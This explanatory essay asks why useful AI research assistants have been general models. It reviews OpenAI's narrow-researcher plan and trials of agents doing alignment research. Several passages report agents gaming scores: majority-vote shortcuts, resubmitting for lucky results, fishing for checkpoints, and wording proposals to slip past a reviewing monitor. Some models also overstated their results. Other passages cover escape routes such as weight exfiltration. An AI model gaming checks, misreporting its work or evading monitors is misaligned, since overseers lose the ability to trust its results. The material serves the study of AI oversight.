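# Why useful AI research assistants have so far been general-purpose models

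## The plan for a narrow AI alignment researcher, and what counts as narrow

An AI research assistant does part of a researcher's work, such as reading papers, writing code, running experiments or suggesting what to try next. Between 2023 and 2026, most of the practical help that AI gave to machine-learning researchers came from general-purpose language models, which people also use for everyday tasks such as drafting letters. This matters for a proposal in AI safety to build an AI that can do the research needed to make later AI safe but lacks the wider abilities that would make it dangerous. Whether the pattern counts against the proposal depends on why systems built only for research have contributed less. A narrow AI researcher may be impossible, possible but too expensive, or something that hardly anyone has tried to build.

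Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Much of it is experimental. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) describes training a language model to write critical comments on its own summaries. People who were given these comments found 50% more flaws on average, and the gain held up for summaries that human writers had deliberately made plausible but wrong. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, described a related measurement in a 2023 podcast interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Researchers plant a flaw in an answer and train a model to tell the flawed version from the original. They then ask the model for a critique and count how often it mentions the flaw. If the model picks out flawed answers far more often than its critiques mention the flaws, it can detect problems that it is not reporting.

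Other alignment research consists of argument. Suppose one AI system is trying to help its developers and another only behaves that way while they are watching. Leike told the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2023 that the two look identical under observation, so a developer has to work out what evidence could distinguish them. Part of his answer was to keep training methods separate from the tests used to check a system, because a developer who trains a system on the tests learns only that it can pass them. Researchers can work this out by reasoning alone, and an experiment that ignores it may be worthless.

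### How developers build the models

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build today's language models in stages. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing power. The model spends weeks or months learning to predict very large amounts of text and code, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour or strengthens chosen skills. Developers may show the model worked examples or use reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they earn a higher score. Post-training can take much less computing power than pretraining. OpenAI reported that post-training for InstructGPT, an early model that followed instructions, took less than 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's pretraining, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback. People preferred its answers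 to those of a pretrained model a hundred times larger.

A general-purpose model is trained on broad data and can be used for many unrelated tasks. The most capable of these models at any given time are called frontier models. A purpose-built system is trained or designed for a single field or task, though it may start from a general-purpose model. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a work loop. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one.

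### OpenAI's plan and what became of it

Leike and two colleagues, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, set out the plan for OpenAI in August 2022. They thought it would be very hard to find an alignment method that kept working however capable AI became. They proposed to build and align a system that could do alignment research faster and better than people can, and to hand it more and more of the work. Human researchers would spend their time reviewing its output, which the three believed was much easier than producing it. They wrote that "we only need 'narrower' AI systems", with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and they expected these to be easier to align than general-purpose systems or systems much smarter than people.

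They chose language models as the starting point. These models come "preloaded" with knowledge from the internet, including knowledge of human values. By default, they argued, the models are not independent agents and do not pursue goals of their own. Much alignment research also consists of tasks that a person can pose in words or code. In a December 2022 essay, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike Argues for Alignment Optimism*, Leike contrasted language models with an older picture of AI. A few years earlier, advanced AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would pursue simple scores such as survival and know little about what people value.

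The plan came with the caveat that the least capable model that can help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use unless it is properly aligned. If so, developers would have to solve most of the alignment problem before they got any help with it.

The plan also calls for narrow ability while relying on about the broadest training material in existence, a tension that OpenAI's post does not discuss. The text that contains knowledge of human values also describes how people lie to one another and how intruders break into computers. The post gives no procedure for keeping the useful part and leaving out the rest. Its examples of post-training make a broad model more obedient and more truthful, but they do not make it narrow.

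That same year, Leike called the goal a minimal viable product for alignment, after the business term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. The system would need to be just capable and aligned enough to speed up the work of aligning its successors. Leike argued that it could do this without access to the open internet, and without telling people everything it knew, so long as some of what it told them was useful. But he cautioned that experimental alignment research looks much like other machine-learning research day to day, so a system able to do it may also be able to speed up AI development in general. Later writers kept the term and sometimes set a higher standard. *Can we safely automate alignment research* uses it to mean safe automation of the field at or above the level of the top human experts.

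OpenAI made the goal a company project in July 2023, when *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". Leike would lead the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI gave them four years and committed 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. The announcement did not describe the researcher as narrow.

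"Human-level" was a loose description too. Leike told AXRP that the system's skill profile would not match a person's, since language models at the time could recall more facts than anyone alive but were poor at arithmetic. He therefore expected AI to take over alignment research one type of task at a time rather than one employee at a time. He wanted it to reach 99% or 99.9% of the tasks, because the work left to people limits how much output can rise. If people still do a tenth of the work, output can rise at most tenfold, even if the machine does the rest instantly. If they do a hundredth, the limit is a hundredfold, and if they do a thousandth, it is a thousandfold.

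That arithmetic counts against a narrow system, because any type of task it cannot do limits the gain, and the tasks vary a good deal. Leike sorted them into engineering, which covers setting up and running experiments, and deciding which questions to study and what to try next. He expected the wider field to automate the engineering anyway, and thought alignment teams should concentrate on automating the choice of questions, where experts disagree most. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* that alignment cannot be isolated as a narrow, safe domain.

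By January 2026 Leike had moved to Anthropic, the developer of the general-purpose model Claude. In *Alignment is not solved* he wrote that the automated alignment researcher was in sight and would come from incremental improvements to existing models. Later that year, researchers tested agents called automated alignment researchers. Leike's target is still "a model that's as good as us at alignment research", but he now emphasizes whether people can trust the model and says little about what it should be unable to do.

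### Three senses of narrow

People call an AI system narrow in at least three senses. A system has narrow training if its developers trained it only on material from one field. It has narrow ability if it can do work in only one field, whatever material it learned from. It has narrow permission if its operators allow it to do only one job, even if it could do others.

The argument that a narrow researcher would be safe depends on its limited abilities. A system that cannot deceive its operators or break into a computer still cannot do so if a safeguard fails. Limiting what a system is permitted to do protects people only while the restriction holds. Narrow training matters mainly as a way to limit the system's abilities.

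AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the usual example of a narrow system. It learned from biological data and can't help with unrelated subjects such as law. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), lists it as narrow AI, meaning AI trained for a specific task or family of tasks. A widely used ranking by Morris and colleagues, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, classifies it as "Superhuman Narrow AI". Yet Bengio and colleagues count its successor, AlphaFold 3, as general-purpose, because people can adapt models of this kind to several other jobs, such as predicting how proteins interact, finding the sites where small molecules bind, and designing certain peptides. Both classifications are defensible, since AlphaFold 3 is broad for a biologist but very narrow for someone worried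 that an AI might persuade people to release it from a laboratory.

A general model post-trained for coding is purpose-built, because its later training aims at one kind of work. OpenAI's 2022 plan named one, Codex, among the models whose later versions might serve as a foundation for research assistants. But such a model's pretraining was broad, and further training on programming need not remove what it learned before. If it can still discuss history or draft a persuasive letter, it is specialised but not narrow in ability. Many systems that companies sell as specialists are of this type, so their successes shouldn't count as evidence that narrow researchers work.

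Confining a frontier model to one experiment narrows its job but leaves its abilities unchanged. Operators might give the model a dataset, a training script and a score to improve, and cut off its internet access, a practice known as sandboxing. The arrangement then depends on how well the confinement holds. The abilities that worried Leike in the AXRP interview included breaking through security to copy the model's own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) elsewhere, and persuading an engineer to copy them. A confined general model may have either ability, and either could let it escape.

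Narrowness of ability also comes in degrees. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose five levels of generality for agents, the highest being a system that can do every human cognitive task. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) presents this scale as a reply to Morris and colleagues, who distinguished only between narrow and general systems. An alignment researcher needs to program, handle statistics, read papers, write clearly and judge arguments. A system with only those skills would still rank well above a protein predictor on any such scale. Morris and colleagues also treat learning new skills as a mark of general ability, and research constantly requires it. So "narrow" in the plan can only mean narrower than a frontier model in the respects that matter for danger.

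### Narrow and non-agentic

Breadth and agency are separate properties of an AI system, and a developer might try to limit either one. A language model that answers one question and then stops can have broad knowledge, since it may have been trained on most of the public internet, but it sends no messages and runs no programs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, chooses a long series of moves to win a game but can only play Go.

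OpenAI's plan relied on limiting a model's agency at least as much as its breadth. Leike told AXRP that a model knowing a lot of facts "isn't particularly scary". He proposed that developers measure how well a model can lie coherently, persuade people and escape, and compare these abilities with its usefulness for research. On this view, a model could know all of French poetry and still be a suitable researcher, as long as it was good at alignment work and bad at deceiving people.

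Leike also thought that the system would not need long-term goals. People could give it small, well-defined tasks, such as reading a finished paper and suggesting the next experiment, and then combine the results by a general recipe, as early scaffolds such as Auto-GPT did. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, doubted that this would work, because choosing the next experiment well requires keeping the larger aim in mind. Leike agreed that the system had to be given that aim, and said he would put it in the instructions. A person would immediately judge whether each suggestion looked promising, so that training would never reward the system for how a years-long project turned out. He accepted that this might produce a weaker researcher, but said that an alignment researcher only has to be useful to the people who run it, whereas a chatbot with the same weakness would lose customers.

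But combining small tasks is itself a form of scaffolding. When enough of them are joined in a loop, the whole system may pursue a distant goal even though no single step does, so a developer can turn a passive model into an agent without retraining it. Since 2022, training has also moved towards making models agents. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike describes how reinforcement learning became far more important, and how some of the early models trained heavily with it cheated on programming tests or scored high on deception. He reports that fairly simple changes to training greatly reduced such behaviour in later models. The remark that language models are not agents out of the box, however, no longer fits the models that do most of the research work, because developers now train these broadly capable, broadly trained models to act.

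## What general models have done in alignment and machine-learning research

Language models were doing small pieces of alignment research within a year of OpenAI's plan. In May 2023, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, write a short description of what each of 307,200 neurons in the older GPT-2 responded to. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activity on a piece of text, and the researchers scored the description by comparing the prediction with the real activity. Most descriptions scored badly, and only about a thousand accounted for most of their neuron's behavior when it was most active.

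In July 2025 Anthropic reported on auditing agents, which are copies of Claude that use a scaffold to look for hidden flaws in other models. In one test, an agent had to find a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and the rate rose to 42% when another agent combined the findings of many separate investigations.

In the GPT-2 work, people designed the whole procedure and GPT-4 carried out steps of it. The auditing agents chose their own questions and tests. In 2026, researchers let agents invent training methods.

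### The weak-to-strong trial

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers study this problem by using a weak model to train a stronger one. The weak model makes mistakes, and ideally the stronger one learns the intended task without copying them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a trial in which agents looked for better ways to train the stronger model.

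The agents' score was the "performance gap recovered":

performance gap recovered = (student's result − teacher's result) ÷ (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result is the student's score after training on correct answers. Suppose the teacher gets 60% of questions right and the student's best possible result is 80%. A student that gets 75% has recovered 0.75 of the gap, and one that does no better than its teacher has recovered none.

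Two Anthropic researchers set the human baseline by spending seven days improving four of the most promising published methods, using two small public models from the Qwen family. They recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days. Each agent had a protected workspace, background notes on training, code storage, a shared forum and a remote server that scored each idea. Anthropic also gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting hint, such as changing how much weight the training data carried. The agents did the rest themselves, from proposing ideas to analysing the results, and recovered 0.97 of the gap. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in model use and training, or $22 per agent-hour.

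The agents developed their methods on chat tasks, and the best two did less well when Anthropic tried them on mathematics and coding. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still double the human baseline. The runner-up recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. Anthropic also applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, using the training system it uses for its products, and found no statistically significant improvement. It tried only one idea there and used a simple scoring method, so the result may be weak evidence about the approach in general. But Anthropic also concluded that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they are given.

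Some agents found ways around the task. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On a coding task where the student had to predict whether a program was right, an agent ran the program against some tests instead. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. Both tricks took only the ordinary statistics and programming skills that any useful machine-learning researcher needs, so a narrower system could probably have found them too.

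The trial also gave some evidence about how much structure to impose on a model. Without the different starting hints, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the human researchers. Requiring each agent to follow a fixed workflow of proposing ideas, then writing a plan, then writing the code badly hurt progress. Agents that were free to organise their own work ran small tests of an idea before committing to large ones.

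### Ten alignment failures

In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner extended the approach from the single problem in the weak-to-strong trial to ten problems in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The agents, now running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time and had to find ways to train it out of small public models.

In each run, four agents first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Five other agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searched the web again, ranked a few candidate methods and wrote a short paper on its top choice. The agent had to explain the motivation, training data and training objective in the paper before seeing any results for that method, so that it could not change its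 explanation to fit the score.

Another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the code. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied the behaviour of a more capable model or had a larger model write the training examples. A second monitor checked that the code matched the paper. If both approved, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agent posted the score and code where the other four agents could build on them. It then began its next round in a fresh session, with a file of notes on what it had already tried.

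Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the scoring program calculated how far the method had moved the model from its untrained score towards a perfect score, as a share of the gap between the two. It then took the geometric mean of these shares, which lowers the score when results are uneven. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 40% on another would score 60%, but one that closed 90% on the first and none on the second would score zero. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

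The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap:

| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it has internally marked as false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
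| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in a disguised form | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape its answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an unneeded advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
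| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Gains on these benchmarks could have come from learning the benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues hid an additional benchmark for each fault from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The improvements also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. They held up in almost every comparison under Petri, an open-source tool that simulates longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the resulting method did not generalise, so the success depended partly on people having assembled several good tests of the same fault.

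For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in technical AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults. Each person had up to eight hours. The best agent-written method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. The size of the lead depends on whether average or best results are compared. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while six human proposals closed 20% on average, but Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

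The human researchers were also at a disadvantage because they could not revise an idea after seeing its score. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and humans. It is good evidence that agents can produce and test many workable methods, but it doesn't settle whether their individual ideas are better than a researcher's.

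An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, while the study paid its human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost about $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The agents' figure excludes the computing power used for training. Any specialised research model would have to compete on price with these general-purpose agents.

Most of the agents' methods were variations on published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their proposals trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique already in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In a small test on sycophancy, removing the literature survey reduced the share of the gap the agents closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the shared forum reduced it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing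 internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition had only one run, so these results are suggestive at best, but they are consistent with agents taking a known technique and improving it over many rounds.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed a researcher to give them a starting idea. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. But all the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the experiment only compared who picked the starting point.

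A monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found cheating in 39 (2.4%). In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping that random variation would raise its score. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or worded a proposal to get a forbidden step past the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result. The monitor worked partly because the agents tended to write down what they were doing, and Anthropic warns that future models may not.

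In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one, with roughly 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit. The released version of Opus 4.8 closed 72%. Sonnet's task was narrower, though, because it was optimising for the ten faults that the audit measured, while a company's full alignment training also has to deal with other faults, such as political bias.

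All ten faults were suitable for automation because public benchmarks for them already existed. The agents would have had nothing to optimise against for a fault that nobody had noticed or that appeared only rarely. The benchmarks also measure behaviour, so they cannot distinguish a model that has become honest from one that has learned to look honest in tests, a problem Leike raised in 2023. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks.

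### Use inside AI companies

Company records cover the everyday work that trials leave out. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate uses ratings from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason to treat it as rough.

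Surveys of staff have problems too. Anthropic surveyed its employees about their use of its models and, in an earlier report, cited the results as evidence about risk. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems and their risks, reviewed that report in May and thought the results showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. By February 2026, METR (2026) had new data suggesting that later models do speed programmers up, but the trial had become less reliable, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI.

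METR's most thorough study of how much AI speeds up AI research came in November 2026. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the earlier period as March 2024 to October 2025. The team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

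The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lorica reports that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Readers also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and adds that those models had plausibly already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

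Even METR's highest estimate is far below the 45-fold rise in code per engineer. The two figures measure different things, but we would expect a gap if writing code is only part of the work, since the remaining tasks limit the overall gain, as Leike pointed out. The amount of code a model writes is therefore a poor guide to how much research it makes possible.

These records show that a general model does a large part of the work at one leading AI company and probably speeds that work up. They are weaker evidence about alignment, because METR measured how quickly Anthropic's models were becoming more capable, not how quickly its alignment research was advancing. They also don't show that Claude was the best tool. Anthropic makes Claude and its staff have easy access to it, so they would probably use it heavily even if a specialised system could do some of the work better.

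### Research without a ready-made score

Much research cannot be scored automatically, so a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer and notice when an approach has failed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on such research in July by giving them the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that new data no longer resemble the data it was built for. The papers' original authors graded the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

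The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. They handled the engineering without help, except for one fault in the scaffold. They searched the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of eleven collaborators on the study had wrongly predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. But the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

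The rejected papers failed mainly because of the agents' poor judgement. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the ones the authors had started from, but dropped them after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human experts later identified, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their claims rather than changing their experiments. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, they saw nearly all the same problems.

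Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at such work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own views about how to answer the questions, but neither result was close.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a scored test that also required a new idea, set by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The agents had to invent a post-training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. In that paper's technique, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and no internet access.

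Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of its gain, but the method made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training in search of lucky results, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound newer and more useful than they were. In its reasoning, Fable described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. People therefore had to check every result, which reduces the time the agents might save.

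Newer models had probably seen the paper during training and still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published technique. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several poor experiments. Since these models already knew the idea, part of the difficulty must have been carrying it out.

Results look better for the agents when the task is to choose and interpret experiments on a well-defined problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested that skill separately from coding. The model under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model and for the human experts. The eight tasks included choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts, and each attempt had 40 hours on a single chip. The human baseline for each task was the best attempt among 24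 recruited experts.

Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with human experts by the computing time each needed to reach a given score. A model that needed 20 hours where an expert needed 40 was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost $282 per attempt on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

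This is consistent with the failure to reinvent a published technique, because the TasteVal tasks gave quick, reliable feedback and did not require anyone to invent something fundamentally new. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI-written solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was absent from the literature. None of the human solutions did either, so combining and adapting known methods was enough to do well. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. The models were also worse than the best people at telling a real improvement from chance, because they rarely repeated an experiment to see how much its result varied.

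In TasteVal, the models' efficiency on research tasks rose closely in line with their scores on an index of general capability, though the relationship became steeper after late 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training directly for the ability to choose good experiments, and that the improvement may be a by-product of general progress. If so, companies have been getting better research assistants without setting out to build them, and a system trained specifically for this skill could do better still.

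Epoch AI has also tested AI models on its own everyday work, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in October that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the group's standards on average. Epoch's follow-up in November put Claude Fable 5.2 at 82%, but no model fully met the standard Epoch expects of its staff on any task drawn from its own work. On research tasks, the models still tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts.

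### Research scaffolds around general models

Some of the systems called AI scientists are scaffolds around a language model. *AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one, AutoSci, that takes a project through reading the literature, forming ideas, running experiments, writing a paper and answering reviewers. It stores what it learns about papers, methods and past experiments as linked notes that later projects can use. At difficult stages, several agents propose, debate and review ideas. When the system revises itself in response to feedback, it changes its notes, written procedures and workflow templates. The specialisation is in the software and files around the language model, and the underlying skills in reading, coding and writing come from the model.

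Qian and colleagues tried AutoSci on two projects, one on making programs run faster on AI chips and one on drug discovery. Automated reviewers gave the resulting papers 6.3 and 5.8 out of 10. Those scores are weak evidence of quality, because in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, one automated reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of the papers that human experts later rejected. The two projects also don't show how much AutoSci's elaborate structure added. Measuring that would require comparing it with the same model in a simpler scaffold.

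General models can also do useful machine-learning work in scientific fields without a scaffold built for each field. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), all four agents running on general models improved on published results on average across 20 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest mean gain, at 10.4%, but more than half of that came from two benchmarks, where it improved the published result by 64.4% and 46.4%. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a slightly lower mean gain but was the best agent on nine benchmarks, compared with six for Opus.

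None of these trials included a narrow AI research system. They compared general models with people, with published results or with one another, so they show what general models can do but not that a narrower system would have done worse. The weak-to-strong problem would have suited such a comparison well because it needed only two small public models and had a clear score, and Anthropic has published the code and data.

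## Direct comparisons of specialised and general systems

Researchers in programming, medicine and finance have given specialised and general systems the same tests, a comparison that is missing for AI research. Most of the specialised systems whose origins are public began as general-purpose models, which their developers then trained further or surrounded with special software. Results from these systems can show what specialisation adds to a broad model, but not how well a system would do without broad training.

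The specialised and general systems in a direct comparison usually differ in other ways too. One may be newer or larger, or have more computing time for each question, and any of these differences could determine the result.

### OpenAI's programming models

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) compares a specialised system, o1-ioi, with two general-purpose models, the earlier o1 and the later o3. o1 was a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI adapted it into o1-ioi to compete in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students.

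OpenAI specialised o1 in two steps. First it continued the model's reinforcement learning with an emphasis on hard programming problems, which made the resulting model, o1-ioi, better at writing and testing C++ programs. Then its engineers designed a procedure for choosing which programs to submit. The olympiad has six problems worth 100 points each, divided into subtasks, and allows 50 submissions per problem. o1-ioi wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, so the procedure had to discard nearly all of them.

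The procedure chose between candidate programs mostly by running them. o1-ioi wrote small programs to generate random test inputs, and others to check that the inputs obeyed the problem's rules. OpenAI's software ran the candidates on these inputs and grouped those whose outputs were all identical. It ranked the groups using a learned scoring function and penalties for failed tests, with weights that OpenAI had tuned on earlier olympiads. It then submitted programs from the top-ranked groups, beginning with the hardest subtasks.

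OpenAI measured each step on simulated contests from CodeForces, a website that hosts programming competitions and rates the people who enter them:

| System | CodeForces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra coding training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
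| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation raised the rating by 541 points, but the extra training accounted for only 134 of them. The largest gain, 285 points, came from discarding programs that failed the tests supplied with the problem. That filter does not require a specialised model, and o1 might have gained from it too.

At the olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 randomly chosen candidates per problem would have scored 156 on average, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. It still missed many good programs. With 10,000 submissions per problem instead of 50, o1-ioi would have scored 362.14, just above the threshold for a gold medal.

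OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems with the same limit of 50 submissions, and it scored 395.64. The procedure was much simpler. o3 wrote about a thousand programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which the model had used the most computation. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checks that engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. When a solution was hard to verify, it often wrote a slow but simple second program and compared the two programs' outputs.

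Specialisation helped the model OpenAI had in 2024, but by the following February a general model did better without it. The study does not isolate the effect of generality, however. o3 had more reinforcement learning than either of the other models, and the version that took the olympiad test had more recent training data. OpenAI also does not report what share of o3's training was programming problems, so o3 may have practised more programming than the specialised model. A cleaner test would give two copies of one model equal amounts of further training, one on programming and the other on a broad mixture. Testing o3 with o1-ioi's selection procedure would also help, since a specialised o3 might beat the ordinary one.

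OpenAI stopped building contest models after o1-ioi. At the 2025 olympiad it used several general-purpose reasoning models together and finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*. That September its models solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison (2025) said the company had not trained any model for the contest or used special software to choose the answers.

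Something similar happened in mathematics. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad* reports that specialised systems were well ahead of general ones at the Olympiad until 2025, when OpenAI and Google reached gold-medal level with what appeared to be general models. Neither model was publicly available at the time, and the general models that were available did not score enough for a bronze. "General" in these announcements means that the company did not train the model for one particular contest. Such a model may still have had a great deal of training on mathematics and programming.

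### NVIDIA's olympiad system

NVIDIA kept working on specialised contest systems, using models whose weights anyone can download. Its first result needed no specialised training. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had the general model gpt-oss-120b write 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 olympiad. They grouped the programs by their outputs, much as OpenAI had, and then had the model judge pairs in a tournament. The 50 submissions chosen this way scored 446.75, enough for gold, compared with 300.10 for 50 chosen at random.

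NVIDIA also trained models for coding contests, and reported on them in September 2026 in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026). The team collected 22,000 past problems and had a general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, write worked solutions to them. They then trained two of NVIDIA's general models to imitate these solutions, producing Nano-CC, with 30 billion parameters, and Ultra-CC, with 550 billion. They also trained Nano-CC with reinforcement learning on programming problems, which would have cost too much for Ultra-CC.

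Both models worked inside a procedure named GenCorrect. In each round the model writes up to 200 programs for a problem, and the software submits ten that differ from one another. The model then sees the scores and some of the best programs so far, and tries again. Five rounds use up the 50 submissions. Ficek and colleagues report the effect of each stage on the 2025 olympiad, in points out of 600:

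| Stage | Nano-CC | Ultra-CC |
|---|---|---|
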